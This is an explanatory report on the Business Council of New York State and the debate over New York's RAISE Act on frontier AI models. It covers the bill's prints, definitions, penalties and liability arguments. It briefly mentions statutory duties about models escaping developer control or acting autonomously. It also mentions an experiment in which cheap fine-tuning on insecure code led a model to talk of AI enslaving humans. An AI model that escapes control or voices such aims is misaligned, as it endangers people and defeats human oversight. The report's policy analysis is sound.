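# The Business Council of New York State's case against the RAISE Act

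## What is the Business Council, and what did the RAISE Act require?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version that passed applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It required them to write and publish a plan for preventing disasters, report dangerous incidents to the state, and keep a model out of use if it posed too great a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

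*New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the RAISE Act as inspired by California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill on September 29, 2024, after stiff resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The veto, which Morgan Lewis attributes to concern that the bill could stifle innovation, gave opponents of the RAISE Act a precedent.

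### The Council and its interest in AI

The Business Council of New York State, Inc. (the Council) is an Albany-based group that lobbies for employers in general. In 1914, manufacturers met in Buffalo to plan a response to new labor laws, and an association grew out of that meeting. The association merged with the Empire State Chamber of Commerce in 1980 to form the present organization, according to the Council's *About The Business Council*. The Council's first chairman was the head of IBM.

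The Business Council of New York State has over 3,300 members, according to its 2025–2026 report, *The Voice for New York State Business*. They include companies, trade and professional groups, and local chambers of commerce. Small businesses make up 76% of the membership, but some members are very large corporations. Together the members employ more than 1.2 million New Yorkers. Annual dues range from $385 to $100,000, so one member paying the maximum contributes as much as about 260 paying the minimum.

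Six lobbyists and a legislative assistant work under the Council's executive vice president, Paul Zuber. Its political action committee, founded in 1976, gives money to candidates and gets most of its funds from members' dues, up to $99 from each eligible member. An affiliated legal fund challenges laws and regulations in court. The Council also takes credit for more than a dozen vetoes by Governor Hochul in 2025, including vetoes of bills to widen wrongful-death suits and to let people sue companies in New York over events elsewhere. This is the Council's own account of its influence, and the governor may have had other reasons for the vetoes, but it does show that the Council concentrates its effort on the governor once a bill has passed.

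The Business Council of New York State was late to put AI on its agenda. Its *2025 Legislative Agenda* (2025), from the January before the RAISE Act was introduced, has no item on AI; the nearest entries call for a privacy law like Connecticut's and a framework for self-driving vehicles. Its *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) has a heading for technology. By April 2026, *The Business Council Government Affairs Team* (2026) listed artificial intelligence among the portfolios of one lobbyist, Chelsea Lemon, along with antitrust, banking, consumer affairs and telecommunications. That October, the Business Council announced that it had hired Will Williams to lead its advocacy on AI and technology, as well as consumer affairs and financial services.

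The Business Council's members are mostly small employers, and it takes positions on AI bills because those members use AI and many of the bills in Albany would regulate use. It argues against bills in memos in opposition, which are short public statements that an interest group sends to legislators. The Business Council of New York State's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* opposes the New York AI Act, a separate bill on discrimination by automated systems. That bill would require repeated outside audits of businesses that use AI in important decisions about people, and the Council cites testimony that a first audit costs between $20,000 and $50,000. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes requiring yearly reports on AI and jobs from every business with more than 50 employees. The Business Council of New York State's *S934-A (Gonzalez)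 / A3411-B (Vanel)* objects to requiring warning notices on chatbots that a company uses only internally.

The RAISE Act put duties on companies that train the largest models, but not on a shop or hospital that buys access to one. Any effect on most Council members would have been indirect, through the price or availability of AI tools or through the example the law set for later bills.

The Council did not oppose the bill's Assembly sponsor, Bores, on everything. A week after the signing, the Bloomberg Government article *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) named him as the Council's ally in a plan to find outdated state laws with AI and repeal them. The following May, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), the Council opposed another Bores bill, on chatbot features unsafe for minors, though it said it shared the bill's aim.

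### The bill as it passed

New York's legislature gives a bill a new letter each time it amends the text, and each version is called a "print." Both houses passed print B, which is numbered S6953-B in the Senate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gives the full text. Almost everything in the bill depends on two definitions.

The first is "frontier model." A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and the computing cost more than $100 million. That cost was calculated using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. It covered only the final training run, not salaries, data or abandoned experiments.

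A model also counted as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computing for it cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Without the distillation provision, a developer could have released a cheaper near-copy of a covered model without any duties under the act.

The second definition is "large developer," which determined who had to comply. It meant a person or firm that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Training a single full-scale frontier model already cost that much, so the spending test mattered only for a firm that had trained nothing but distilled models. At $6 million each, such a firm would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model. Accredited universities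 were exempt for their academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the duties passed to the buyer. The act applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer had its offices.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer had to have caused the harm, or materially helped to make it possible, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence). The definition would not have covered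 a theft of $1 billion by people who used a model but directed it at each step.

When another person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

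Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for reducing the risk of critical harm. The plan had to cover:

- protections against critical harm, and cybersecurity against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers
- the tests for unreasonable risk, and for whether someone could misuse or modify the model or it could escape its developer's control
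- the senior staff responsible for compliance

The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive information, and send this version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those offices could ask for a fuller copy, redacted only where federal law required it. The developer had to keep the complete protocol, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. It also had to review the protocol every year.

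The bill also required a large developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred it from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. It defined neither "appropriate" nor "unreasonable," so the developer would have to decide what those words meant, and a court might later review that decision. Deploying included a company's own use of its model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

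Developers had to report safety incidents to the same two state offices within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), unauthorized use, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events counted only if they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm, so developers did not have to report ordinary chatbot errors. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a plain description.

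The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation. The bill expressly gave private persons no right to sue under it, but an injured person kept any claims available under other laws.

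Gounardes argued that these requirements should become law because companies had already promised to meet many of them. His office wrote in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that many major AI developers had voluntarily committed to safety plans, but that no law required them to keep those commitments and a company under competitive pressure might cut corners.

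### How the text changed before the vote

Bores's Assembly bill dates from March 5, 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Gounardes's Senate bill followed on March 27. The Senate issued print A on June 3 and print B on June 9. Both houses passed the Senate bill on June 12, with the Assembly taking it up in place of its own. The Senate vote was 58 to 1, and the co-sponsors included the Republicans Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello, according to *New York S 6953*, from the legislative tracker PRIA.

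The March text was much stricter. The New York State Senate's copy of the original print includes a yearly outside audit, protections for whistleblowers, and a requirement that any firm about to become a large developer write a safety plan before training began. It would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and let courts hold affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. The New York State Senate's print A kept all of these provisions, some with slight changes, but print B dropped them.

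| Provision | Original print (March) | Print A (June 3) | Print B (June 9, passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of computing cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of computing cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety plan before training, for firms about to qualify | Yes | Yes | No |
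| Clauses on liability in contracts and among affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum cost for a distilled model to count | None | None | $5 million |
| Express statement that private persons gain no right to sue | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney general | Homeland Security division | Both |

The change in penalties favored the developers that spent the most on computing. The March text set maximum penalties as percentages of the total computing cost of all a developer's frontier models, and print A replaced them with fixed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The two methods gave the same maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million. For one that had spent $1 billion, print A cut the maximums by four fifths, from $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat. For a developer just over the $100 million threshold,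 the fixed caps were about double what the percentages would have given.

Print B also narrowed the definition of critical harm. Earlier prints covered a model that acted with "limited" human intervention, while print B required no meaningful intervention. Under the earlier prints, a developer was also responsible for another person's act if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely." Print B replaced this with a much stricter test that had three conditions. Other edits were unfavorable to the industry. Print A dropped an exemption for conflicting federal contracts, and print B added actual critical harm to the list of reportable incidents.

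These dates help show which version of the bill opponents were addressing. A joint letter from several associations, hosted by the R Street Institute (2025), is from May, so its signatories were responding to the original print, which included audits and percentage penalties. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, addressed its letter to the legislative leaders on June 10, a day after print B appeared, and cited the bill by number without specifying the print.

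The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9, almost six months after the vote. In New York, when the Senate passes a bill first, its sponsor can ask to have it held, according to *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* by the government-relations firm MultiState. The governor can use the time to negotiate changes to the wording in exchange for a signature.

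## What did the Council say against the bill?

The Business Council of New York State has made no known statement on the RAISE Act. In the weeks when the legislature amended and passed the bill, the Council put out press releases on unemployment insurance debt, wetlands rules, tariffs and a civics contest, but none on AI. While the bill waited for the governor that fall, the Council campaigned against a packaging bill and published a report on the state's business climate. It put out no release on the signing in December.

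These gaps are weak evidence, because the Council often opposes a bill without issuing a press release. It wrote three memos against AI bills, dated between April 20 and May 9, 2026, but none of the ten press releases it issued from March 18 to May 13 was about them. It could likewise have written a memo on the RAISE Act in 2025 without issuing a release. It is unclear whether the Council opposed the bill, supported it or took no position.

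The Council did fight other bills in public that year. Two days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the Council's president, Heather Mulligan, published *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act* (2025), an op-ed objecting that the health privacy bill went far beyond other states' consumer data laws and would raise costs for everyone. The Council had joined more than 50 organizations in asking Hochul to veto that bill.

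In the fall of 2026 the Business Council of New York State campaigned harder still against bills on surveillance pricing, the practice of charging customers different prices based on their personal data. It called on Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to veto them, and published a poll in which support for one such bill fell 37 points after voters heard that they would lose discounts, which is how the Council reads the bill. The privacy and pricing bills would have affected many ordinary businesses, while the RAISE Act bound a few AI developers. That may explain the Council's silence on the RAISE Act, but the Council has never given a reason.

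### Groups that did oppose the bill

The Council is easy to confuse with the Business Council of Westchester, a separate organization for one suburban county north of New York City. A Westchester council executive, former Assembly member John Ravitz, wrote an op-ed after the RAISE Act passed, *As Westchester Embraces AI, RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, asking Hochul to reject the bill. A local paper, River Journal, ran the same piece as *As Westchester Embraces AI, The RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, and in that version Ravitz says the group has over 1,000 members.

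Ravitz wrote that overly broad rules could stop businesses from exploring AI, and that if development slowed, so would progress in the tools New Yorkers rely on. The bill gave businesses that use AI no duties, so his argument depends on developers responding to it by delaying a product, charging more for it, or keeping it out of the state.

The two business councils are allies. They took members to Washington together in the spring of 2025, along with the Bronx Chamber of Commerce. That July, they were separate signatories to a letter asking Hochul to veto a bill on reporting who owns companies. The Business Council of Westchester (2025) published the letter. Mulligan has briefed the Westchester group's board on the Council's business-climate report. But Ravitz signed the op-ed only as an executive of the Westchester group, and these ties don't make him a spokesman for the Council.

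The Council did not sign the joint letter that technology groups sent to legislative leaders in May 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) dates the letter to May 12 and quotes its complaint about a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" for developers. The full list of signatories is in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*:

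- five industry and startup groups: Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and Engine
- NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies
- two think tanks, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom
- Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed as an individual

No New York employers' association is among them. NetChoice also wrote to Hochul on its own, five days after the bill passed, to urge a veto. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued for NetChoice that the bill would, among other things, wrongly place liability on developers and add to a patchwork of state rules.

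A broader letter is perhaps more telling because it came from groups much like the Council. On June 9, 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business associations asked the U.S. Senate for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules, which would have kept New York from enforcing the RAISE Act. Statewide employers' groups from Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania signed. The only signatory from New York was the Capital Region Chamber, which covers the Albany area. The Council did not sign, but it may still have agreed with the letter, since organizations decline to sign for many reasons.

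### The Council's work with Bores

By late December 2025, Bores was about to introduce a bill for the Council's plan to use AI to help repeal outdated state laws, and his office had shared a draft with Bloomberg Government. The plan covered thousands of laws that the Council considered unfriendly to business. Mulligan called the bill a first step to "get rid of the junk."

The plan grew out of a long-standing complaint about state regulation. Mulligan's briefing to the Westchester board included the Council's report's figures for New York, which were 300,095 regulations containing 17 million words. That is about 57 words per regulation, so the count probably covers individual requirements rather than whole rules. The Business Council of New York State (2026) also called for using Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutes, to review the state's rules.

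The Council was therefore on good enough terms with Bores to run a joint project with him just as his AI safety bill became law. This makes it less likely that they fought bitterly over the bill, but it is not evidence that the Council approved of it. A trade association has to work with the same legislators on dozens of subjects, and a plan to remove old statutes doesn't commit either side to a position on frontier models.

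### How the Council argued against other AI bills

The Council's 2026 memos on AI all came after the RAISE Act became law, but they show how it reasons about the subject. In them, the Council accepts the sponsors' aims but criticizes the drafting. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), for example, it supported stopping chatbots from fraudulently posing as doctors or lawyers, but warned of unintended consequences from the bill as written. Only some of the memos' arguments would also apply to the RAISE Act.

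The Council's most heated objection to the New York AI Act, the bill on discrimination by automated systems, was that it would let private persons sue. The bill would also have presumed the defendant at fault unless it proved otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard. The Council predicted a "litigation frenzy" against small firms that cannot afford a trial and so have to settle. Its example was a Long Island Dairy Queen whose owners faced a $6 million suit over how often they paid their staff. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees. The former workers each got less than $200.

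This argument does not apply to the RAISE Act, which only the attorney general could enforce and which contained no presumption of fault. In *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected aggressive state enforcement. But the Council says it wants enforcement by the attorney general alone, which it called "the more appropriate model" in its May 2026 memo on chatbots and minors.

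**Audits.** The New York AI Act would have required a business to get an outside audit within six months of putting an AI system into use, another within a year of submitting the first, and then one every two years. Besides objecting to the price, the Council wrote that no accredited auditors or agreed standards yet existed, and that the bill would further limit the choice of auditors by excluding any firm that had done other work for the client in the past twelve months. It also feared that auditors would be able to decide which products could launch.

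The objection about missing standards could have applied to the RAISE Act's earlier prints, but not to print B, which dropped the audit. The complaint about cost never fit the bill well. The Council's upper figure for a first audit, $50,000, is 0.05% of the $100 million in computing that made a company a large developer. However, an audit of a frontier model would presumably cost far more than an audit of a hiring tool.

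**Vague terms.** When the Council calls a term vague, it often means that the definition covers too much. It wrote that the chatbot bill's term "advanced chatbot" would cover homework tools, coding assistants and customer service bots, and that a ban on first-person pronouns would make it unsafe for a shopping assistant to tell a customer "I found three options for you." The RAISE Act is hard to attack on this ground because it defined the models it covered by amounts of computation and money, which developers can look up in their own records.

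At other times the Council means that a company cannot tell what would count as compliance. It asked how a company facing "massive liability" under the New York AI Act was supposed to comply without objective standards. It also argued against the bill on AI and jobs, saying that employers could not separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to ordinary restructuring, yet would face penalties for failing to report the number. Of all the Council's arguments, the one about unclear compliance applies best to the RAISE Act, which left "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" undefined and carried penalties in the millions of dollars.

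**Trade secrets.** The Council also feared that the jobs bill would expose how companies use AI, even though the state would publish the reports only in aggregated form. The RAISE Act let developers leave trade secrets out of their published safety protocols, but the state could still obtain them. A company that doubted the state could keep secrets would have had the same complaint about that act.

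**Duplication.** In its memo on the New York AI Act, the Council pointed out that existing laws prohibit discrimination by AI systems and that the attorney general's office had testified that it was enforcing them. In its chatbot memo, the Council asked legislators to wait and see how the state's law on AI companions worked, since that law had been in force for only about six months. Neither is a strong argument against the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, because New York had no earlier law on frontier models.

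Unlike the Council's other arguments, its argument about federal law could apply to almost any state AI bill. It told legislators that Congress was working on national AI rules and would probably override the jobs bill, leaving businesses with an "expensive, short-lived compliance structure." The strength of this argument depends on whether and when Congress acts. On consumer privacy, however, the Council has not waited for Congress, and wants New York to avoid "a patchwork of laws" by adopting a statute like those of Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey or Virginia. By that reasoning, a New York law on frontier models would be more acceptable the more closely it matched another state's.

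The Council came closest to the subject of the RAISE Act in its chatbot memo, because it defended companies that build models for others to use. The chatbot bill defined "responsible party" to include the developers of underlying models and the cloud companies that host them. The Council objected that these firms have no direct relationship with the end user and cannot control what the chatbot's operator does. It called this "liability without control" and predicted that developers would restrict access to AI services in New York as a result. It also complained that an operator acting in good faith would face penalties of $25,000 per violation with no chance to fix the problem first.

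The RAISE Act also gave developers no such grace period. It could attribute to a developer harm that someone else inflicted with its model, but only under print B's three conditions. Most of the duties concerned things a developer controls, such as its tests, security and decision to deploy. The Council's phrase would fit best where a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download and alter, because the developer cannot recall them.

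## Who would have had to comply, and what could they be liable for?

Only a large developer could violate the RAISE Act. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores said the number of such companies was in the single digits, or maybe double digits. He was discussing an earlier print of the bill, and print B was narrower. The definitions still produce some odd results in edge cases, which three invented companies help illustrate.

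### A manufacturer that uses a chatbot

If a Buffalo manufacturer with 40 employees pays for a chatbot that runs on a frontier model and uses it to draft price quotes, the company "deploys" that model under the bill, which defines the word to include simply using a model. But the duties that come with deployment fall on the model's large developer, so the manufacturer has nothing to write, test, publish or report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* likewise interprets the enacted law as not regulating ordinary users as a separate class.

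According to the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), Gounardes said when he explained his vote, "I'm not talking about your chatbots or using ChatGPT." He was right that users had no duties under the bill, but not quite right about chatbots, because the developer of the model behind one had all the duties if that model crossed the thresholds.

The manufacturer could still face indirect costs, possibly including some under its contract with the developer. Print B dropped the earlier ban on shifting liability onto customers and added a clause letting a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm or a violation. A developer could therefore have asked business customers to cover losses arising from their use of the model. It is unclear whether a New York court would have enforced such a term to cover a state penalty.

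Developers might also have raised prices, though the paperwork alone would have given them little reason to. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. These are chatbots' guesses rather than a developer's figures, and Rinehart's broader argument was that official estimates of such costs tend to be too low. But even at $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $1.4 million, or $1.40 per user for a developer with a million paying users. Bores used the estimate to support the bill in the Assembly debate, repeatedly citing an opposition memo, apparently Rinehart's, as saying that compliance would take one employee.

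A developer might also have withheld a model from New York. The bill covered any model operating even partly in the state, so the developer would have had to shut out its New York customers and its own New York staff. Saving $1.4 million would not justify that for a large company, but avoiding liability might. The manufacturer's exposure therefore depends on how much liability the developer had reason to fear.

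### A startup that adapts an open model

Many startups build on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A startup that spent $200,000 on computing to adapt such a model to read medical bills would not be a large developer, because it would not have spent $100 million training frontier models. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, made the same argument in response to the claim that the bill would burden startups.

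A small company could have acquired the duties only by buying all the rights in a frontier model, say from a failing laboratory. It would then have become the model's large developer regardless of its own spending. Downloading a model under an open license would not have made a company its large developer, because the original developer keeps its rights.

The text is less clear about whether the adapted model is itself a frontier model. If it counts as a new model, only the startup's $200,000 of computing counts, which is far below the threshold. If it is the old model with some changes, the original's computation and cost arguably count too. The distillation clause covers only the training of a smaller model, so it doesn't settle the question for ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples), which leaves a model the same size. Bores told the podcast that he meant to exclude such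 modifications.

The distillation clause covered a smaller model only if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities", without saying how similar. It also covered only models distilled from a full-scale frontier model, so a model distilled from another distilled model would have been exempt.

The startup could ignore all this, but the laboratory that released the original model had to report every safety incident "affecting the frontier model." If a stranger removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy and used it to plan an attack, whether the laboratory had to report it depended on whether the altered copy was still its model. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), specifically addresses incident reports on modified models, which suggests the negotiators saw a problem here too.

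Encode said the bill had no provisions about responsibility for derivative models. It had none on liability for them, but it required a laboratory's safety and security protocol to cover tests of whether someone could modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The laboratory would therefore have had to consider derivatives before release.

### A laboratory that has spent $500 million on training

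A laboratory could have spent $500 million, five times the threshold, and still had no duties under the bill. The bill counted only each model's final training run, and a full-scale model had to cost more than $100 million by itself. A laboratory that had spent its $500 million on six models, at about $83 million each, would have had no full-scale frontier model, and so no duties unless it had also distilled models from another company's. A laboratory that had spent most of the money on experiments might also have been exempt. The New York State Senate's print A had counted the computing used to train a model without limiting it to the final run, so this change may have exempted some companies.

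The bill also left "final training run" undefined. Developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A company whose costs would fall just under $100 million if only one stage counted would have had a reason to treat the stages as separate runs.

If one of the laboratory's models had instead cost $150 million and exceeded the computation threshold, every duty would have applied. Most are tasks that a compliance officer can check off. Incident reports take some judgment, but Bores gave a sensible rule of thumb on the podcast: a company need not report that an employee forgot to log out overnight, but it must report that China stole its code. The serious arguments about liability concern the duty to have safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, whose requirements are much less clear.

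### How much of the work was new?

The largest developers were already doing much of what the bill required. Gounardes's office noted their voluntary safety plans. Bores said he had sent drafts to five or six major laboratories in 2024, asked for their objections, and revised the bill in response. He told the podcast that the outside audit and the whistleblower protections were essential parts of a bill that was already a compromise. Print B dropped both, so the bill that passed required less of developers than that compromise.

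The bill mostly added legal force to the voluntary plans. A company can quietly abandon a promise. Under the bill, it could still rewrite its protocol, but it had to publish any material change and keep a dated record of revisions. It also had to answer to the state, and it could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in the documents it produced. Hedger, arguing for NetChoice, objected to the publishing duty on free-speech grounds, saying that a law may not force companies to describe the potential harms of their products. He cited a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions do not bind courts in New York.

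In August 2025 the sponsors made a new argument that the bill was workable. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Gounardes and Bores wrote that the signatures showed it was "a lie" to claim that leading developers could not follow such rules.

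The signatures are good evidence that companies could comply, since a company that has prepared a risk plan for the EU can adapt it for New York, and the extra cost should be modest. They are weaker evidence that companies consent to such rules, because the code helps them comply with a law that binds them anyway. They also provide little evidence about liability, because a company can write a safety plan without knowing what a New York court would call an unreasonable risk.

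The sponsors' comparisons have the same weakness. Gounardes asked in his press release whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025) compared the bill to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead. (Wayne Spence leads the Public Employees Federation, a union.) These comparisons make a fair case for taking precautions before a disaster, but carmakers know what a seatbelt is, and a building code specifies what to install. The RAISE Act required developers to install "appropriate safeguards" and left them to work out what those were.

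None of these replies names the Council. The August statement answers unnamed people who call AI safeguards bad for business, and the op-ed answers "some" who say regulation slows progress. Nobody questioned Gounardes on the Senate floor, and he did not mention any opponent. Neither sponsor is known to have replied to the Council about this bill.

### Who answers for misuse?

Hedger's veto request and an essay by Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, together make a strong case against the bill on liability. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, Ebers writes that a frontier model is a general tool, so its dangers depend on what other people later do with it. The developer must judge those dangers before release, without criteria for what counts as an appropriate safeguard, and the attorney general can judge the developer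 after something has gone wrong. Hedger adds that we do not hold a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal uses a word processor to write a fraudulent letter.

Ebers also disagrees with the bill's choice of who must comply. Companies that fine-tune a model or build it into a product know more about how customers will use it, and they can create new dangers by disabling its safety features. He would give them duties too, as the EU's law does, because he thinks responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In his view, the bill is hardest on developers of open models, because they have little or no contact with users.

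Ebers complains of perpetual audits and interference with contracts, but print B has neither, because the legislature removed both before the vote. He is right that fine-tuners had no duties, and fine-tuning can do a lot of damage on a small budget. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code for about $25. The model began to talk about AI enslaving humans. The bill's $5 million floor for distilled models is 200,000 times that amount, and this kind of fine-tuning was not distillation anyway.

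Encode answered that a state can regulate both the people who make a dangerous product and the people who use it. Prosecution of someone who has built a biological weapon may come too late for the victims. Ebers partly agrees, and would require developers to attack their own models in search of weaknesses and to block requests for help with bomb-making.

More seriously, Hedger's argument about misuse treats a limit on liability as a source of it. He lists predicting "reasonably foreseeable" misuses among the burdens on developers. In AGORA's copy of the text, that phrase appears only in the clause that protects developers when another person inflicts the harm. That person's conduct had to be foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of what the developer did, not merely imaginable. The "unforeseen, creative misuses" that Hedger worried about would fail that test. The clause also set two other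 conditions.

The attorney general could sue a developer for breaching a duty, such as through a missing protocol, a late report or a forbidden release, but the bill did not make developers pay for the harm itself. If a developer met every duty and a terrorist still killed hundreds of people with help from its model, the developer would owe nothing under the act. A developer could, however, face a penalty for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone.

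The act barred victims from suing under it, so they would have had to rely on existing injury law. In the Assembly debate, a colleague asked Bores about a plane crash that killed 87 people, too few to count as critical harm. Bores replied that the courts already handled liability after the fact, and that the bill concerned the extreme cases developers should plan for. In a suit under existing law, a victim's lawyer could try to use a breach of the act, or the developer's own test records, as evidence of negligence.

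### What is an "unreasonable" risk?

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Bores told the podcast that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that a more specific rule would soon be out of date. Encode likewise called "unreasonable risk" a standard that is well understood in existing law. That is true for drivers and doctors, because courts have decided thousands of cases about them. But there were no such cases about frontier models, so the first developer sued under the act would have had to help create the precedent.

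Labenz pointed out that if a pandemic would kill 10 million people, a model that raises the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 adds 100 expected deaths, which is the bill's threshold for critical harm. The bill did not specify whether a risk that small was unreasonable or how a developer should measure it. Labenz doubted that anyone could yet give assurances that precise about a model.

Bores replied that developers would largely assess their own work, and would have to act when their own tests showed a danger. But the bill's text barred any release that "would create an unreasonable risk," whatever the developer's tests had shown and even if the developer didn't know about the risk, so a developer could have broken the law through an honest mistake. A rule tied to the developer's own test results would have answered much of the objection, but it would also have given developers a reason to test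 less.

The maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, a tenth of the $100 million in computing spending that made a company a large developer. For the laboratory that had spent $500 million, it was 2%, and the $30 million maximum for a repeat violation was 6%. The bill did not specify how to count violations, so one bad release might have produced several. The amended law set lower penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes. The larger threat to a company of this size was probably that the attorney general could also ask a court to order the model out of use. That could cost the laboratory the income from a model it had spent $150 million to train.

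## Would the law cost New York innovation and jobs, or add to a patchwork of state rules?

Technology groups and investors made an economic case against the RAISE Act in letters to legislators in May and June 2025. They argued that because the act placed duties on developers whose models operated in New York, developers would withhold models from the state or move work elsewhere. New York's startups and employers would then pay more for AI or use worse tools, and investment and jobs would eventually go to other states.

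In the technology associations' letter of May 12, online as the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the signatories warned that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here" and that reviews before release would hurt new model developers most. To show what was at risk, they cited more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, including 35 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) that had together raised over $17 billion.

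On May 29 a group of venture capitalists sent the same leaders a letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They cited $27 billion invested in New York City's AI companies since 2019 and 40,000 "AI-ready workers," and argued that companies deciding where to build would choose places with lighter rules. Much of their complaint was that a shortage of qualified auditors would delay products, but this no longer applied eleven days later, when print B of the bill dropped the audit requirement.

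The AI Alliance gave the most specific account of how the bill could hurt a company that had no duties under it. The group argued that the safest course for the developer of an open model would be to forbid New York companies to use it, and those companies would then have to pay for a closed model or use an outdated free one. This argument depends on developers fearing liability for other people's misuse, and print B limited that liability. A license with such a ban might not have helped a developer much anyway, because someone in New York could still have run a copy and brought the model under the act.

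None of the three letters estimated how many jobs would be lost under the bill. Their figures measure the size of New York's AI sector, not the share of it that the bill put at risk. The same is true of the figures in *New York needs balance in AI*, an op-ed by Alessi, the head of the Business Incubator Association of New York State, which also gave no estimate of job losses. He added that 400,000 New Yorkers work in high-tech jobs, and wrote that the bill would burden small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI, though it gave them no duties. That December, the political action committee Leading the Future ran advertisements claiming that the act would "crush jobs," according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The advertisements were part of a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

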